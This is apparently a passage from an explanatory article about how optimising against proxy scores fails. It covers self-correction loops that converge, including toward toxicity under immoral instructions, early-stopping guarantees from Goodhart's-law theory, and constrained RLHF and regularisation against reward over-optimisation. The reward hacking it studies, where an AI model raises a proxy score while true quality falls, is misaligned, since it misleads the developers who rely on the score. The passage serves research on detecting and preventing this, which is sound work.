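Loops that aim to make text less toxic also tend to settle. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to improve its answer without telling it what was wrong. Over ten rounds of the detoxification task, toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within the first six. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best performance in the first round and stayed there.

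To find out why, they trained a small classifier on Jigsaw comments and used it to measure how strongly the model's internal activations resembled those for toxic text. They also measured how much the model's repeated answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. Over the rounds, the activations settled and the answers became less varied. A simple statistical model could use the change in activations between two rounds to predict, with 83% accuracy, whether this variation had fallen or risen.

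Liu, Mao and colleagues consider convergence desirable, and it does make a loop more predictable for a developer. But when they ran the loop with immoral instructions, the activations also converged, to a state more toxic than with no correction. When they inserted immoral instructions in only rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise normal run, the activations became much more toxic each time, despite the moral instructions in the preceding rounds. Where the loop settles therefore depends on the instructions, and convergence is not evidence that those instructions were good.

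In the first section's model, where quality is x − x²/4 for an amount x of rewriting, a loop can converge while the text gets worse. Suppose a reviser starts at x = 0 and moves halfway to x = 4 in each round. It reaches 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, so each change is half the size of the last. The quality after these rounds is 1, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.23, and it approaches zero. A rule that stops the loop once changes are small would stop it long after the best draft, which came in the first round.

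Even a mathematical guarantee that the loop converges wouldn't solve this problem, because the text it converges to could still be bad. Shrivastava claimed in an earlier version of the project that the loop was a contraction, a process that brings any two starting texts closer together by at least a fixed factor in each round and so always converges to the same text. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nothing shows that language models behave this way.

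Comparing successive drafts also doesn't show whether they keep the meaning of the original. If a loop turns the library comment into "Thank you for sharing your view of the budget" and then changes only the polite wording, it has converged by this measure even though the comment's meaning is lost.

### Early stopping with a guarantee

Under some assumptions, it is possible to stop early enough that the true objective never falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that choose among a finite number of actions in a finite number of situations. They describe an agent's behaviour by a vector η, which lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Another vector, R, lists the proxy reward for each action in each situation, and the agent's total proxy reward J is η · R.

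The true reward is a third vector, which the developer doesn't know. The developer does know that the angle between it and R is at most θ. (Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of both vectors that no change in behaviour can affect.) When training changes the behaviour from A to B, some true reward within that angle would fall if and only if

(J(B) − J(A)) / ‖η(B) − η(A)‖ < sin θ · ‖R‖.

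The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. This gain reaches its maximum, ‖R‖, when the change points in the direction of R, and is ‖R‖ · cos φ when the change is at an angle φ to R. The direction of the true reward may be another θ away on the far side of R, so the true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. With θ = 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of change drops below half its maximum.

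If the true angle is larger than the upper bound for θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the result may be as bad as without early stopping. A second assumption, that each step gains no more proxy reward per unit of change than the one before, is needed only to show that the rule picks the best stopping point for the worst case. If this assumption fails, training may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the true reward still doesn't fall.

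Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

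Language models are far too large to calculate η exactly, and nobody knows the angle between a toxicity score and what readers want. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that one could estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. Even without the guarantee, the theory suggests deciding when to stop by how much the score improves relative to how much the text changes, rather than by a fixed score.

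In the library example, the first revision lowered the toxicity score by 0.48 and deleted two words, a gain of 0.24 per word. The second lowered it by 0.24 with five word changes, a gain of about 0.05 per word. The last lowered it by 0.12 with about 15 word changes, a gain of less than 0.01 per word. A rule that required at least 0.02 per word would have stopped after the second revision, as a human editor would have. These scores are invented for illustration.

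### Limits on the score

Developers can also treat a very high proxy score as a warning. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies training against several reward models at once, each for a different aspect of the text. The method sets a limit for each reward model at the point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better text, and trains the language model not to exceed it.

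This approach assumes that developers can find that point, which takes experiments with some measure of the true objective. It also assumes that the same proxy score will mean the same quality in later training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found evidence against the second assumption. They repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and three smaller proxies, and included the method of Moskovitz and colleagues for comparison. That method kept the proxy score near its limit as intended, but the gold score continued to change. Many different texts can have the same proxy score, so a model's output can keep changing while the score stays constant. Dai, Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran the comparison themselves, so another team might have found better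 limits.

Their own method discourages words that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. When neither of two answers contained such words, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better 75.9% of the time. For answers that did contain them, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The number of these words rose sharply when the older methods began to over-optimise, so it could warn of the problem even when the score looks normal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes using early-stopping indicators to halt training before quality collapses. However, counting unlikely words, like penalising unfamiliar answers, would miss a bad text made of ordinary words.
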